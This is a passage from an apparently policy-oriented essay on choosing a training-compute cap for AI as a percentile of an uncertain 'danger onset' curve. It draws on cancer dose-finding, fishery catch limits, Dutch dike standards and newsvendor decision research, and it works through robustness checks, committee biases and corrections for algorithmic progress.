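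Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, also warn that changing α may make some versions of the method escalate incoherently, which means giving the next patient a higher dose just after someone has had a severe reaction. A government that raised its accepted probability on a fixed schedule could similarly raise a compute cap just after a serious AI incident.

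#### Results and resistance

Nobody learns a real drug's exact MTD, so researchers test the method mainly on simulated patients whose MTD they set in advance. In simulations by Babb and colleagues, a smaller share of patients received overdoses than under the continual reassessment method, a rival statistical design, and the MTD estimates were about as accurate.

Rogatko and colleagues compared overdose control with accelerated titration, which in its standard form doubles the dose from one patient to the next until moderate side effects appear, then raises it in smaller steps with groups of three. They simulated a thousand trials in each of nine scenarios, with α at 0.25 and a target of 33% for severe reactions. Under overdose control, the rate of severe reactions stayed near or below the target. Accelerated titration was mostly safe too, but nearly half the patients had severe reactions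 when its starting dose was at the MTD. It also gave fewer patients a dose near the MTD. One of them helped invent overdose control, though they also tested it on simulated patients who did not fit its assumptions.

They ran this study because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved earlier trials that used overdose control, rejected it for a trial in 2012 and required accelerated titration instead. The FDA wanted fixed limits on dose increases, and no increase after a third or more of the patients at one dose had severe reactions, "even if the model recommends it".

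Most trials use a simpler rule, known as 3 + 3. Doctors treat three patients at one dose and raise the dose if none has a severe reaction. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose, and if two or three do, they lower it. The rule does not specify a probability of overdosing. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found this design in 74% of trials from 2020 to 2022, down from 88% in an earlier review. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) describes overdose control as overly conservative when combined with a common statistical model, and discusses rules that also weigh the chance of an underdose.

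Designers can combine a percentile with fixed limits. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) uses a percentile to choose the next dose but limits the increase to a preset amount. The limit protects patients if the distribution is wrong, while a lower percentile would protect them only partly.

### Fisheries

Since 2006, US law has required annual catch limits that prevent overfishing, which usually means killing fish faster than the rate that gives the largest sustainable yield. Scientists can only estimate that rate and the number of fish in the sea, so almost any fishing carries some risk of overfishing.

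In response to the law, *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels* (Shertzer, Prager and Williams, 2008) proposed that managers choose an acceptable probability of overfishing in any one year, called P* ("P-star"). A computer model then finds the matching catch. It creates thousands of versions of the fish stock, with different numbers and ages of fish, and removes a trial catch from each, allowing for the fact that actual catches miss their targets. It calculates how often fishing exceeds the limit, which is itself uncertain, and adjusts the trial catch until that frequency equals P*. It then moves the stock forward a year and repeats the process.

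According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), a risk policy based on probability should give at least a 50% chance that the permitted catch does not cause overfishing, which limits P* to 50%. Under the critical-fractile rule, this limit means treating overfishing as at least as costly as lost catch. The regional councils that manage fisheries may consider the economic, social and ecological trade-offs of being more cautious, but the federal guidelines don't tell them how to turn these into a number. The NMFS, the federal fisheries service, has noted that the guidelines lack the force of law.

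Shertzer and colleagues argue that P* should always be below 0.5, since a value of 0.5 would mean overfishing in half of all years. They work through six values from 0.05 to 0.30, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 2.3. They treat P* as a choice for managers rather than deriving it from costs, and think stating it openly makes decisions more transparent.

The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) requires greater confidence of avoiding overfishing when a stock is small or when the species' biology makes it vulnerable. The critical-fractile rule would also require greater confidence for such stocks if overfishing harmed them more. If scientists cannot produce a probability distribution, one fallback listed in the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) is to fish at 75% of the rate that gives the largest sustainable yield.

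#### Small risks and better data

If the years are independent, a yearly overfishing risk (P*) of 0.1 gives a 41% chance of overfishing at least once in five years, and a P* of 0.3 gives 83%. Managers can accept these odds because one year of overfishing rarely destroys a stock.

Caution may also reduce catches less than it first appears to. When Shertzer and colleagues applied the method to gag, a grouper found off the southeastern United States, a lower P* meant smaller catches at first. But the stock then grew faster, so the gap between catches under lower and higher values of P* shrank over the seven years of managed fishing.

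More accurate control of catches also allowed larger catches at the same risk. This happens whenever the accepted probability is below one half, because a narrower distribution raises the low percentiles. Fishers therefore gain from better data, and a compute cap set at a low percentile would give developers a similar incentive. On the illustrative curve, reducing the standard deviation from 1.5 tenfold steps to 1 raises the cap for R = 9 from 1.2 × 10^26 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers would gain from a narrower curve even if the evidence didn't justify it, so someone else should judge whether the curve has really narrowed.

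#### What happened to fish stocks

Grimm (2026), in *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data*, reports that a record 96% of US fish stocks were not subject to overfishing in the government's 2025 assessment. The figure fits the view that catch limits work, but it doesn't test any particular P*, since councils use other rules for some stocks and other restrictions also reduce fishing.

Simulations can isolate the effect of the rule. *An evaluation of acceptable biological catch (ABC) harvest control rules* (Wiedenmann, Wilberg and colleagues, 2016) found that even modest safety margins for scientific uncertainty generally limited overfishing. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* points out that managers still need to know more than P*. P* gives the chance that a catch will exceed the limit, but not how far it might do so or how much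 damage would follow.

### Flood defences

On 1 February 1953, a storm flood broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, and this flood was far higher than any before it. The government's Delta Commission asked for advice on how high the new dikes should be, and the mathematician David van Dantzig treated the question as an economic problem.

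van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, started from tide records. The yearly chance that the sea rises above a dike of height H falls exponentially with height:

p(H) = p₀ e^(−a(H − H₀))

Here H₀ is the present height, p₀ is the present yearly chance of a flood, and a measures how quickly the chance falls with each metre added. If the sea tops the dike, everything behind it is lost, at a cost V. Each extra metre of dike costs k. A fund of p(H)V/r, earning interest at rate r, would cover all expected future losses.

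Raising the dike slightly costs k per metre and reduces the necessary fund by a·p(H)·V/r per metre. The best height makes the two equal, so the acceptable yearly chance of a flood is

p(H) = rk / (aV)

A flood that overtops the defence causes the whole loss at once, as in a catastrophe with a fixed cost, so the best height depends on the probability density of flood levels at that height. With an exponential curve, that density is a constant multiple, *a*, of the probability of a higher flood, so fixing one fixes the other.

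Van Dantzig used 42 million guilders for the cost of a metre, 20 billion guilders for the loss, 2.6 for a, and 2% for the interest rate after subtracting economic growth. With these cautious figures, the formula gives an acceptable chance of about 1 in 60,000 a year. He then added the slow sinking of the land, which required regular repairs and a higher dike.

#### Doubtful numbers and human lives

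Several of these figures were little better than guesses. Van Dantzig therefore looked for a height that would be safe under the worst realistic value of each one, which came to 6.73 metres. He thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about everything at once and suggested roughly 6 metres. The sea would exceed that height about once in 25,000 years under his pessimistic figures, or about once in 200,000 years under the curve he fitted to tides at Hook of Holland.

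He also had to decide how much to add for human lives. As a trial figure, he doubled the value of the property at risk, which gave a total loss of 20 billion guilders. Because the probability of flooding falls exponentially as the dike gets higher, doubling the loss raises the best height by only about 27 centimetres. Even a large disagreement about the value of life therefore has little effect on the height.

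Van Dantzig did not think science could settle that dispute. He wrote that the multiplier for lives and for the disruption caused by a flood "requires a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists". He added that scientists already make part of this decision when they choose best estimates for poorly known figures. Anyone who draws the probability curve for a compute cap has the same hidden influence on the decision.

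#### When the stakes grow

The formula remained in use for decades. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, noted that Dutch cost-benefit studies still relied on it, but he thought it needed correcting. CPB, the Dutch economic planning bureau, wrote in the study's press release that the legal flood standards were based on an incomplete and incorrect weighing of flood damage against the cost of prevention.

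The main error in van Dantzig's solution was to return the chance of a flood to the same level after each round of dike building, even though each flood destroys more as a country gets richer. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, showed that the quantity to control under economic growth is the expected yearly loss, which under some conditions should stay within a constant range. The acceptable probability of a flood therefore has to fall as the value behind the dike rises. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* presents a later model with an exact formula for the best sequence of dike improvements, and uses it to derive efficient standards.

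The same problem affects any percentile a regulator sets once and keeps. If AI systems come to run more of the economy, a loss of control could do more damage while the benefit of another tenfold step in compute stays the same. R would then rise, and the old percentile would be too high even if nobody had learned anything new about where danger begins.

### Staying below any known risk

A regulator who distrusts all the probabilities could stay at a level known to be safe. Environmental economists call this a *safe minimum standard*. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1952 for resources that might collapse if overused. For an endangered species, the standard could be a minimum breeding population.

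Some later economists defended such standards by arguing that someone who doesn't know the odds should minimize the worst possible loss. They would abandon the standard only if its cost became intolerable. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, object that minimizing the worst loss amounts to treating the worst outcome as certain, and that nobody can say how high a cost is intolerable. They ask instead when ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend a safe minimum standard.

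In their model, a pollutant builds up and decays naturally. A catastrophe is impossible as long as the pollutant stays below a known threshold. Above the threshold it becomes possible but not certain, and its yearly chance grows with the distance from the threshold. Staying at the threshold is best if

A ≥ K + r(r + δ)M / λ

A is the yearly damage after a catastrophe, K is the yearly cost of staying at the threshold, and M is the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution there. Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the pollutant decays, and λ is how steeply the yearly chance of catastrophe starts to rise at the threshold.

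Suppose K is 0.5, M is 1, and both rates are 5% a year. If each unit of pollution above the threshold adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe, the standard is best when A is at least 1. If each unit adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, A has to be at least 50.5.

A regulator therefore needs only minimum values for the damage and for the steepness of the risk. This is less than the regulator would need to calculate the best amount of risk when the standard is not the best policy. But if λ is zero, the first small step beyond the threshold adds almost no risk. Margolis and Nævdal show that accepting some risk is then best, however bad the catastrophe.

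For a compute cap, the similar threshold is the amount of training compute at which danger begins, but its position is unknown. The illustrative curve gives about a 0.4% chance that danger begins below 10^24 FLOP, so even a cap at that level could be unsafe.

Margolis and Nævdal suggest handling an uncertain threshold by starting from its lowest possible position. For compute, though, this can undo their argument for the standard. If the probability that danger has begun rises smoothly from zero at that position, and the risk also grows gradually after onset, the expected risk has a slope of zero there. Some risk is then worth taking, and the regulator must again choose how much. The case for stopping at a proven level is stronger if a catastrophe becomes likely as soon as danger begins.

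### Can a compute cap borrow a percentile?

A government could adopt an accepted probability from one of these fields instead of estimating R. The table shows the cap each probability would give on the illustrative curve, before allowing for evidence from existing models.

| Source of the accepted probability | Probability | Implied R | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in US fisheries guidelines | 50% | 1 | 10^28 FLOP |
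| Common choice in cancer dose-finding | 25% | 3 | 10^27 FLOP |
| Lowest value in the gag grouper example | 5% | 19 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The caps differ by a factor of more than three hundred, and none of these probabilities reflects the costs of an AI catastrophe. A 25% chance of overdosing one seriously ill volunteer, who might benefit from the drug, is little help in deciding what chance of catastrophe a whole population should accept. The estimates of R for AI in the previous section ranged from about 2 to more than 2,000, so a percentile taken from one of these fields could be far too high.

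Doctors and fishery managers also get results that can show whether their probabilities are wrong. A cancer patient's severe side effects usually appear within one treatment cycle of three to six weeks, and doctors can then give the next patient a lower dose. If councils managed 100 stocks for five years at a 10% annual risk of overfishing, they should expect about 50 cases. A hundred cases would be strong evidence that their models understated the risk, and most of the stocks could still recover.

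Compute caps have no comparable record. If a government set ten caps in succession, and each carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe instead of the intended 1%, the chance of no catastrophe would still be about 60%. The first catastrophe might also be irreversible.

Of the three, flood defence is the most like setting a compute cap. Van Dantzig had reliable tide records only from 1888 onwards, far too few years to check a chance of 1 in 60,000. Engineers could still test the curve against ordinary high tides, and they found that the highest floods lay above the line that fitted the rest. This suggested that a different type of storm caused the highest floods. The mathematicians fitted a new line to storms that had followed similar paths. Small AI incidents might serve the same purpose as ordinary high tides, but nobody yet has a curve that connects their frequency to the chance of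 a catastrophe.

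## Calculating the cap and testing how far the answer can be trusted

Once a government has a curve for danger onset and a cost ratio, calculating the cap takes one line. For a normal curve, the best cap on the log scale is

C* = μ + σz

Here μ is the centre of the curve, σ is its standard deviation, and z is the number of standard deviations between the centre and the critical fractile. Tables and spreadsheets give z for any percentile. On the illustrative curve, μ is 28 and σ is 1.5. With R = 99, the critical fractile is 1/100 and z is −2.33, so C* = 28 − 3.49 = 24.51, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

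| Cost ratio R | Critical fractile | z | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10^28 FLOP |
| 9 | 0.1 | −1.28 | 10^26.1 FLOP |
| 99 | 0.01 | −2.33 | 10^24.5 FLOP |
| 999 | 0.001 | −3.09 | 10^23.4 FLOP |

These caps leave out the evidence from existing models, which would raise them if people trusted it. Like the other compute figures below, they come from applying standard formulas to an invented curve and are not published estimates.

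### Which input moves the cap most

Moving the centre of the curve by one tenfold step moves every cap by one step. An error in the standard deviation moves the cap by z times the error, so it matters more as R rises. With R = 99, raising the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 lowers the cap by a factor of about 15, whereas moving the whole curve down one step lowers it by a factor of 10. With R = 9, the same increase in the standard deviation lowers the cap by a factor of 4.

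The cap is less sensitive to the cost ratio, R, than people arguing about the ratio might expect. Doubling R from 99 to 198 lowers the cap by a factor of 2.4, which is about half a year's growth in frontier training compute at the recent pace. Estimates of R have to differ by a factor of ten or more to change the cap about as much as ordinary disagreements about the curve do.

| Curve for danger onset | R = 9 | R = 99 | R = 999 |
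|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative curve | 10^26.1 | 10^24.5 | 10^23.4 |
| Centre at 27 instead of 28 | 10^25.1 | 10^23.5 | 10^22.4 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 10^26.7 | 10^25.7 | 10^24.9 |
| Standard deviation of 2 | 10^25.4 | 10^23.3 | 10^21.8 |

As with catch limits for fish, greater uncertainty lowers the cap whenever R is above 1. With R = 9, increasing the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 raises the chance that danger begins below the old cap from 10% to 17%, so the cap has to come down. When R is below 1, the critical fractile is above the median, so greater uncertainty raises the cap. With R = 1/3, the cap is at the 75th percentile, and the same increase in standard deviation raises it from 10^29.0 to 10^29.3. At R = 1, the spread doesn't affect the cap.

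Du, Han and Zuluaga (2012), in *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model*, describe the same split for shops. When demand is less predictable, a shop should generally order more of a product that sells for more than twice its cost, and less of one that sells for less than twice its cost. If an overshoot is worse than an undershoot, not knowing where danger begins is a reason for a lower cap, though people sometimes cite it as a reason for a government not to restrict training.

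#### What a wrong cap costs

An error in the inputs matters only as much as the extra loss it causes. If each tenfold step of undershoot is a loss of 1 unit and R = 99, the best cap on the illustrative curve has an expected loss of 4.0 units, mostly from forgoing safe models. The expected loss rises to 4.5 units for a cap ten times lower and 5.5 for one ten times higher. It is 5.5 units for a cap a hundred times lower and 14.2 for one a hundred times higher.

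The exact level is therefore not critical, but setting the cap too high adds more expected loss than setting it too low by the same amount. Someone who has calculated a cap of 10^24.5 and doubts the inputs loses little by rounding down to 10^24. The expected loss at the best cap is proportional to the standard deviation, so research that justified reducing the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1 would cut that loss by a third.

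### Thicker tails

The normal curve is a convenient assumption, but its tails are thin. A Student-t distribution is also a symmetric bell curve, and it gives more probability to extreme values. It has a parameter called degrees of freedom, and lower values make the tails thicker.

Suppose danger onset follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, centred at 28 and with the same scale of 1.5. The middle half of its probability lies between 10^26.9 and 10^29.1 FLOP, compared with 10^27.0 and 10^29.0 for the normal curve. An expert asked for that range could hardly tell the two distributions apart. But the cap for R = 9 falls from 10^26.1 to 10^25.5 FLOP, and the cap for R = 99 falls by a factor of about two thousand, from 10^24.5 to 10^21.2. With R = 999 the cap would be 10^12.7 FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in a few thousandths of a second.

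Part of that drop comes from extra spread, because a Student-t curve with this scale has a standard deviation of 2.6. Rescaling the curve to a standard deviation of 1.5 raises the cap for R = 9 to 10^26.6 and the cap for R = 99 to 10^24.1, the latter only about three times lower than under the normal curve. The cap for R = 999 is still 10^19.2, more than ten thousand times lower than under the normal curve. So two people who agree on the centre and the standard deviation can still disagree greatly about the 0.1th percentile.

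When R is high, the cap depends on the tail of the curve, which is its least certain part. A government should therefore publish the caps it gets from at least two tail shapes that fit the same central estimates. If the two caps differ by a factor of a thousand, the choice between them depends on someone's judgement about the tail, and the public should know who made that judgement.

### If nobody knows the distribution

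One objection to the method is that nobody knows the distribution of danger onset, so any figure for its 1st percentile is made up. Shops face a milder form of this problem when they sell a new product. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf proposed a rule for a shop that knows only the mean of demand and its variance (the square of the standard deviation). Many demand distributions share the same mean and variance. For each possible order size, Scarf found the distribution with the worst expected result, then chose the order size for which that worst result was best.

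The derivation is short. Let an undershoot cost 1 per step and an overshoot R per step. The expected loss from a cap C is then

(R + 1)/2 · E|C − D| + (R − 1)/2 · (C − μ)

where E|C − D| is the average size of the error in either direction. The first term charges every step of error the average of the two costs. The second corrects for direction, so that an overshoot comes to R per step and an undershoot to 1.

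Only the first term depends on the shape of the curve. The average size of the errors can never exceed their root mean square, √(σ² + (C − μ)²), and it reaches that value when every possible error has the same size. Putting the root mean square into the formula gives the worst expected loss for each cap, and the cap that minimizes it is

C* = μ − (σ/2)(√R − 1/√R)

For the illustrative mean and standard deviation, this gives 10^26.0 FLOP with R = 9 and 10^20.6 with R = 99. The first is almost the same as the normal-curve cap for the same R, and the second is about eight thousand times lower. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) recounts that Scarf himself noticed that his order quantities were very close to those for a normal curve between about the 5th and 95th percentiles and moved away from them beyond that range. A small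 difference on a log scale can still be a sizeable factor in FLOP, and at the 5th percentile Scarf's cap is already about four times lower than the normal one.

#### What Scarf's rule protects against

The worst case always has just two possible values for where danger begins. With R = 9, danger begins at 10^23.5 FLOP with 10% probability and at 10^28.5 FLOP with 90% probability. With R = 99, it begins at 10^13.1 FLOP with 1% probability and at 10^28.2 FLOP with 99% probability. An H100 can perform 10^13.1 FLOP in less than a hundredth of a second, so the second case is implausible, and critics of Scarf's rule object that its worst cases are often this unrealistic.

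Das and colleagues reply that the order matters more than the worst case used to find it. They show that Scarf's order is also the best one when demand follows a smooth Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, cut off at zero because demand cannot be negative. Its tails are so thick that its variance is infinite. Someone who applies Scarf's rule to a compute cap because the distribution is unknown is therefore acting as if they believed in a particular, very thick-tailed distribution.

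Unlike the percentile rule, Scarf's rule also depends on the scale. A shop cannot order a negative amount, and as Du and colleagues explain, Scarf's rule recommends ordering nothing when demand is too variable for the profit margin. In plain FLOP, the illustrative curve is so variable that the rule would set the cap at zero unless each FLOP of undershoot cost at least 150,000 times as much as a FLOP of overshoot. Anyone who uses the rule for compute therefore has to justify the log scale first.

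#### Minimax regret

Another approach, which the statistician Leonard Savage formalized in 1951, looks at regret instead of loss. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness* (Chen and Xie, 2021) defines an order's regret under a given distribution as the expected profit it gives up compared with the best order for that distribution. Minimax regret chooses the order whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* (Perakis and Roels, 2008) derives these orders for shops that know only a few facts about demand, such as its mean and variance. According to Chen and Xie, Perakis and Roels found that these orders are typically much less conservative than those from Scarf's approach.

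Solving the same problem numerically for the illustrative mean and standard deviation gives a cap of 10^26.5 FLOP with R = 9 and 10^22.3 FLOP with R = 99. With R = 99, the cap is too low if danger is almost certain to begin near 10^28 FLOP, and it forgoes 5.7 steps of safe compute. It is too high if there is a 3% chance that danger begins at about 10^19.4 FLOP, and the regret is again 5.7 units. Moving the cap in either direction would increase one of these regrets.

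The table compares the three methods for R = 99, again counting one step of undershoot as 1 unit. The last two columns cover every curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Method | Cap | Expected loss if the normal curve is right | Largest expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile of the normal curve | 10^24.5 | 4.0 | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Minimax regret | 10^22.3 | 5.7 | 15.4 | 5.7 |
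| Scarf's rule | 10^20.6 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

Scarf's rule nearly doubles the expected loss if the normal curve is right, but lowers the largest expected loss by only about a fifth. Minimax regret provides most of that reduction with half the increase in expected loss under the normal curve. With R = 9 the choice hardly matters, since the three caps differ by at most a factor of about three.

#### Are these rules worth their cost?

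Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013), in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*, tested Scarf's rule and minimax regret against a third approach, which uses the least informative distribution that fits the known facts. If the mean and variance are known and any value is possible, that distribution is the normal curve. They compared expected losses across large samples of random demand distributions, and the third approach did considerably better on average than either cautious rule. It also did better at the 95th and 99th percentiles of loss, where a cautious rule should have the advantage.

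Their result depends on how they drew the distributions, as they acknowledge. Das and colleagues, however, found that at extreme percentiles, when they mixed even a small amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into an ordinary one, the cautious order did better than the order that was best for the ordinary distribution. A cap with R = 99 or more is in that extreme region, so evidence from ordinary stock decisions is a weak reason to dismiss caution there.

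Neither rule really answers the objection, because both still need a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of danger onset is hardly easier to estimate than its 1st percentile. A government could go further and assume only a range. If danger begins somewhere between 10^24 and 10^32 FLOP, minimax regret puts the cap a fraction 1/(1 + R) of the way up the range on the log scale, which is 10^24.8 for R = 9 and 10^24.1 for R = 99. The cap then depends mostly on the lower bound chosen for the range.

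Scarf's rule and minimax regret seem most useful as stress tests. If they give nearly the same cap as the percentile rule, the shape of the curve is not worth arguing about. If they give a much lower cap, the percentile rule's cap depends on a tail nobody has measured, and the government can look for evidence that rules out the lowest values before it accepts a cap thousands of times lower.

### How people choose when the costs are unequal

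Even people who know the distribution and the costs tend to choose badly. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) asked 34 business students at Duke University to order stock for an imaginary product over 30 rounds. The students knew that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency, and unsold units were worthless. In half the rounds a unit cost 9 francs, so ordering one too many was three times as bad as ordering one too few, and the best order was 75. In the other half a unit cost 3 francs and the best order was 225.

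The average order was 134 when the best order was 75, and 177 when the best order was 225. Both averages were too close to the average demand of 150, a pattern called the pull-to-centre effect. An order of 134 is at the 45th percentile of demand, which would be right if R were about 1.2 instead of 3. Ordering 134 instead of 75 cut the expected profit by 61%. The students could look up the profit distribution for any order before choosing, and they saw the result after each round, but their orders did not improve.

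In a second experiment, 44 students who had studied this exact problem the year before made the same mistake. Schweitzer and Cachon think people may start from average demand and adjust too little, or may want their order to turn out close to actual demand. They rule out simple risk aversion because it would have made all the orders too low.

Other experiments have repeatedly reproduced the finding. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, registered their plan and then repeated the first experiment with 40 students at each of two universities. Average orders at the two universities were 131 and 135 when the best order was 75, and 196 and 178 when it was 225. They also cite earlier studies that found the effect over a hundred rounds and among professional purchasing managers. Bostian, Holt and Smith (2008), in *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center”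 Effect*, found it with doubled payoffs. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022) found it in a mathematically identical game about price gouging, so it does not depend on presenting the task as an inventory problem. Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, combined 24 papers and found the effect very stable.

Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014) object in *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* that researchers had looked only at group averages, which can hide large differences between individuals. But in the original experiment, 29 of the 33 students with usable data ordered too much in their first round at the higher unit cost.

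#### What a committee could do about it

When R is above 1, a pull to the centre makes the compute cap too high. When the best order was 75, the students moved on average only 21% of the way from average demand to the best order. With R = 9 on the illustrative curve, a committee that moved the same fraction of the way would set the cap at 10^27.6 FLOP, more than thirty times too high, and accept a 39% chance, instead of 10%, that danger begins below it. No experiment has tested committees on compute caps, so this only shows how large the error could be.

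Overconfidence would add to it. *The Expectation-Based Loss-Averse Newsvendor* (Herweg, 2012) credits Croson, Croson and Ren with one explanation of the effect, that people underestimate how much demand varies. Participants in the experiments could at least see the range of demand on the screen, whereas a committee would have to make its own estimate of the spread of compute levels at which danger might begin.

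Schweitzer and Cachon suggest separating the forecast from the decision. One group would estimate the curve for danger onset, another would estimate R, and a formula would produce the cap. Schweitzer and Cachon warn that forecasters who know the formula may skew their forecasts to get the result they want. A committee could reduce that risk by collecting complete curves before anyone announces R, so that forecasters do not know which percentile will set the cap.

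*Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* (Lee and Siemsen, 2017) reports three laboratory experiments that split the task by asking people for a forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty and a target percentile instead of an order. Splitting the task could improve results, but not reliably when the best percentile was below 50, because people tended to set their target too high. Any cap with R above 1 is in that range. Splitting the task helped more generally when people also received a suggested order. A committee should therefore calculate the percentile from R rather than choose it by discussion, start from the resulting cap, and give written reasons for any departure from it.

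Practice may also help. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* reports experiments in which people received almost continuous feedback, and with enough of it the pull-to-center effect shrank greatly or disappeared. The improvement could carry over to the ordinary version of the task. Nobody can get such feedback from real compute caps, but committee members could train on simulated ones.

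### A checklist of errors

Most mistakes in calculating a cap leave a visible sign, so someone who did not take part in the calculation can look for them.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong end of the curve | A higher R gives a higher cap |
| Comparing total costs instead of the costs of one more step | R stays the same when the assumed chance of catastrophe changes |
| Measuring the two errors on different scales | Recalculating R for a 1% change at the cap gives a different figure |
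| Averaging danger onset in plain FLOP | The cap is above the median even though R is greater than 1 |
| Drawing the curve too narrow | New estimates keep falling outside the old 80% range |
| Relying on an assumed tail | Two curves with the same middle half give caps more than ten times apart |
| Adjusting the curve to get a preferred cap | The low percentiles move after R is announced, without new evidence |
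| Drifting towards the centre | The committee's cap is well above the calculated one, or hardly moves when R goes from 9 to 99 |

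## Revising the cap as algorithms improve and evidence arrives

As training methods improve, dangerous models take less compute to train, so a cap fixed in FLOP gets looser every year. A regulator has to correct for this drift and decide how to respond to new evidence about danger.

### How fast the required compute falls

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance is usually said to fall threefold each year, a figure that comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. Their central estimate, as reported by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International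 Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Most newer estimates are higher, and all are very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The required compute fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one combines the lines. MIRI forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets only about 2.5-fold, but puts half the weight on the cost of running models, which differs from the cost of training them.

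MIRI's figure is for catching up with what earlier models could do. Developers can catch up partly by training on a larger model's output, which doesn't help them reach a capability that no model has yet.

#### Whether the gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods to find out where the gains in efficiency came from. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Two such scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, produced 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a log scale. Tadepalli calculates that the gains that did not depend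 on scale totaled a factor of only 2.6 from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year.

If that is right, much of the measured progress happened because companies kept buying more compute, which let them get more out of a few inventions, and a cap would end that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a simple model in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing, but it also suggests that a long constraint might lead researchers to find algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

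Ho has doubts about the evidence, partly because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most 10^18. Capabilities also rose in the year before Ho wrote, with little growth in training compute, and Ho finds this easier to explain by better data. Drift may be slow under a cap, but a regulator should not rely on that.

Scale also affects how far a new method should lower the cap. Suppose a result that used to take C FLOP now takes C/f(C), where the gain f grows with compute. As long as harder results still take more compute than easier ones, each percentile of danger onset is divided by the gain at that compute level. On the illustrative curve, the cap for R = 99 is 10^24.5 FLOP and the median is 10^28 FLOP. If the method saves a factor of 3 at the lower level and a factor of 10 at the higher one, the cap falls threefold and the median tenfold. Gains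 measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how much a low cap should fall.

### Correcting the cap for time

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, the whole curve for danger onset slides down by log10 g. The percentile stays the same, so after t years the best cap on the log scale is

C*(t) = C*(0) − t · log10 g

For a threefold fall, log10 g is 0.48, so the cap should come down by about half an order of magnitude a year. This correction and the figures below apply the percentile rule and are not published results. The table shows what happens on the illustrative curve if a government sets the cap for R = 99, at 10^24.5 FLOP, and never changes it. The chance that danger begins below the cap starts at 1%.

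| Yearly fall in required compute | Correction per year, in tenfold steps | Chance after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold (gains that do not depend on scale) | 0.04 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 5% | 16% | 84% |
| 20-fold | 1.3 | 7% | 28% | 98% |

Some laws are hard to amend, so a legislature may have to choose one number for a term of T years. Danger onset only falls during the term, so a cap that is ever above it will be above it on the last day. When the harm is permanent, the legislature should therefore set the cap for danger onset at the end of the term, by subtracting T · log10 g from the cap's exponent at the start. For five years at the threefold rate, this gives 10^22.1 FLOP instead of 10^24.5. If harm built up year by year and ended when the cap came down, the safer early years would partly offset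 the later ones, and the best fixed cap would be about 10^23.0.

Uncertainty about the rate lowers the cap further. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.55 tenfold steps a year. Over two years, this widens the curve's standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.85 steps, and the cap for R = 99 is 10^21.7 FLOP, instead of the 10^22.5 it would be if the rate were known to be tenfold a year. Over five years, the same calculation gives a cap below 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in under a minute. With the rate this uncertain, a fixed cap can't sensibly last five years, so the law needs a way to change it.

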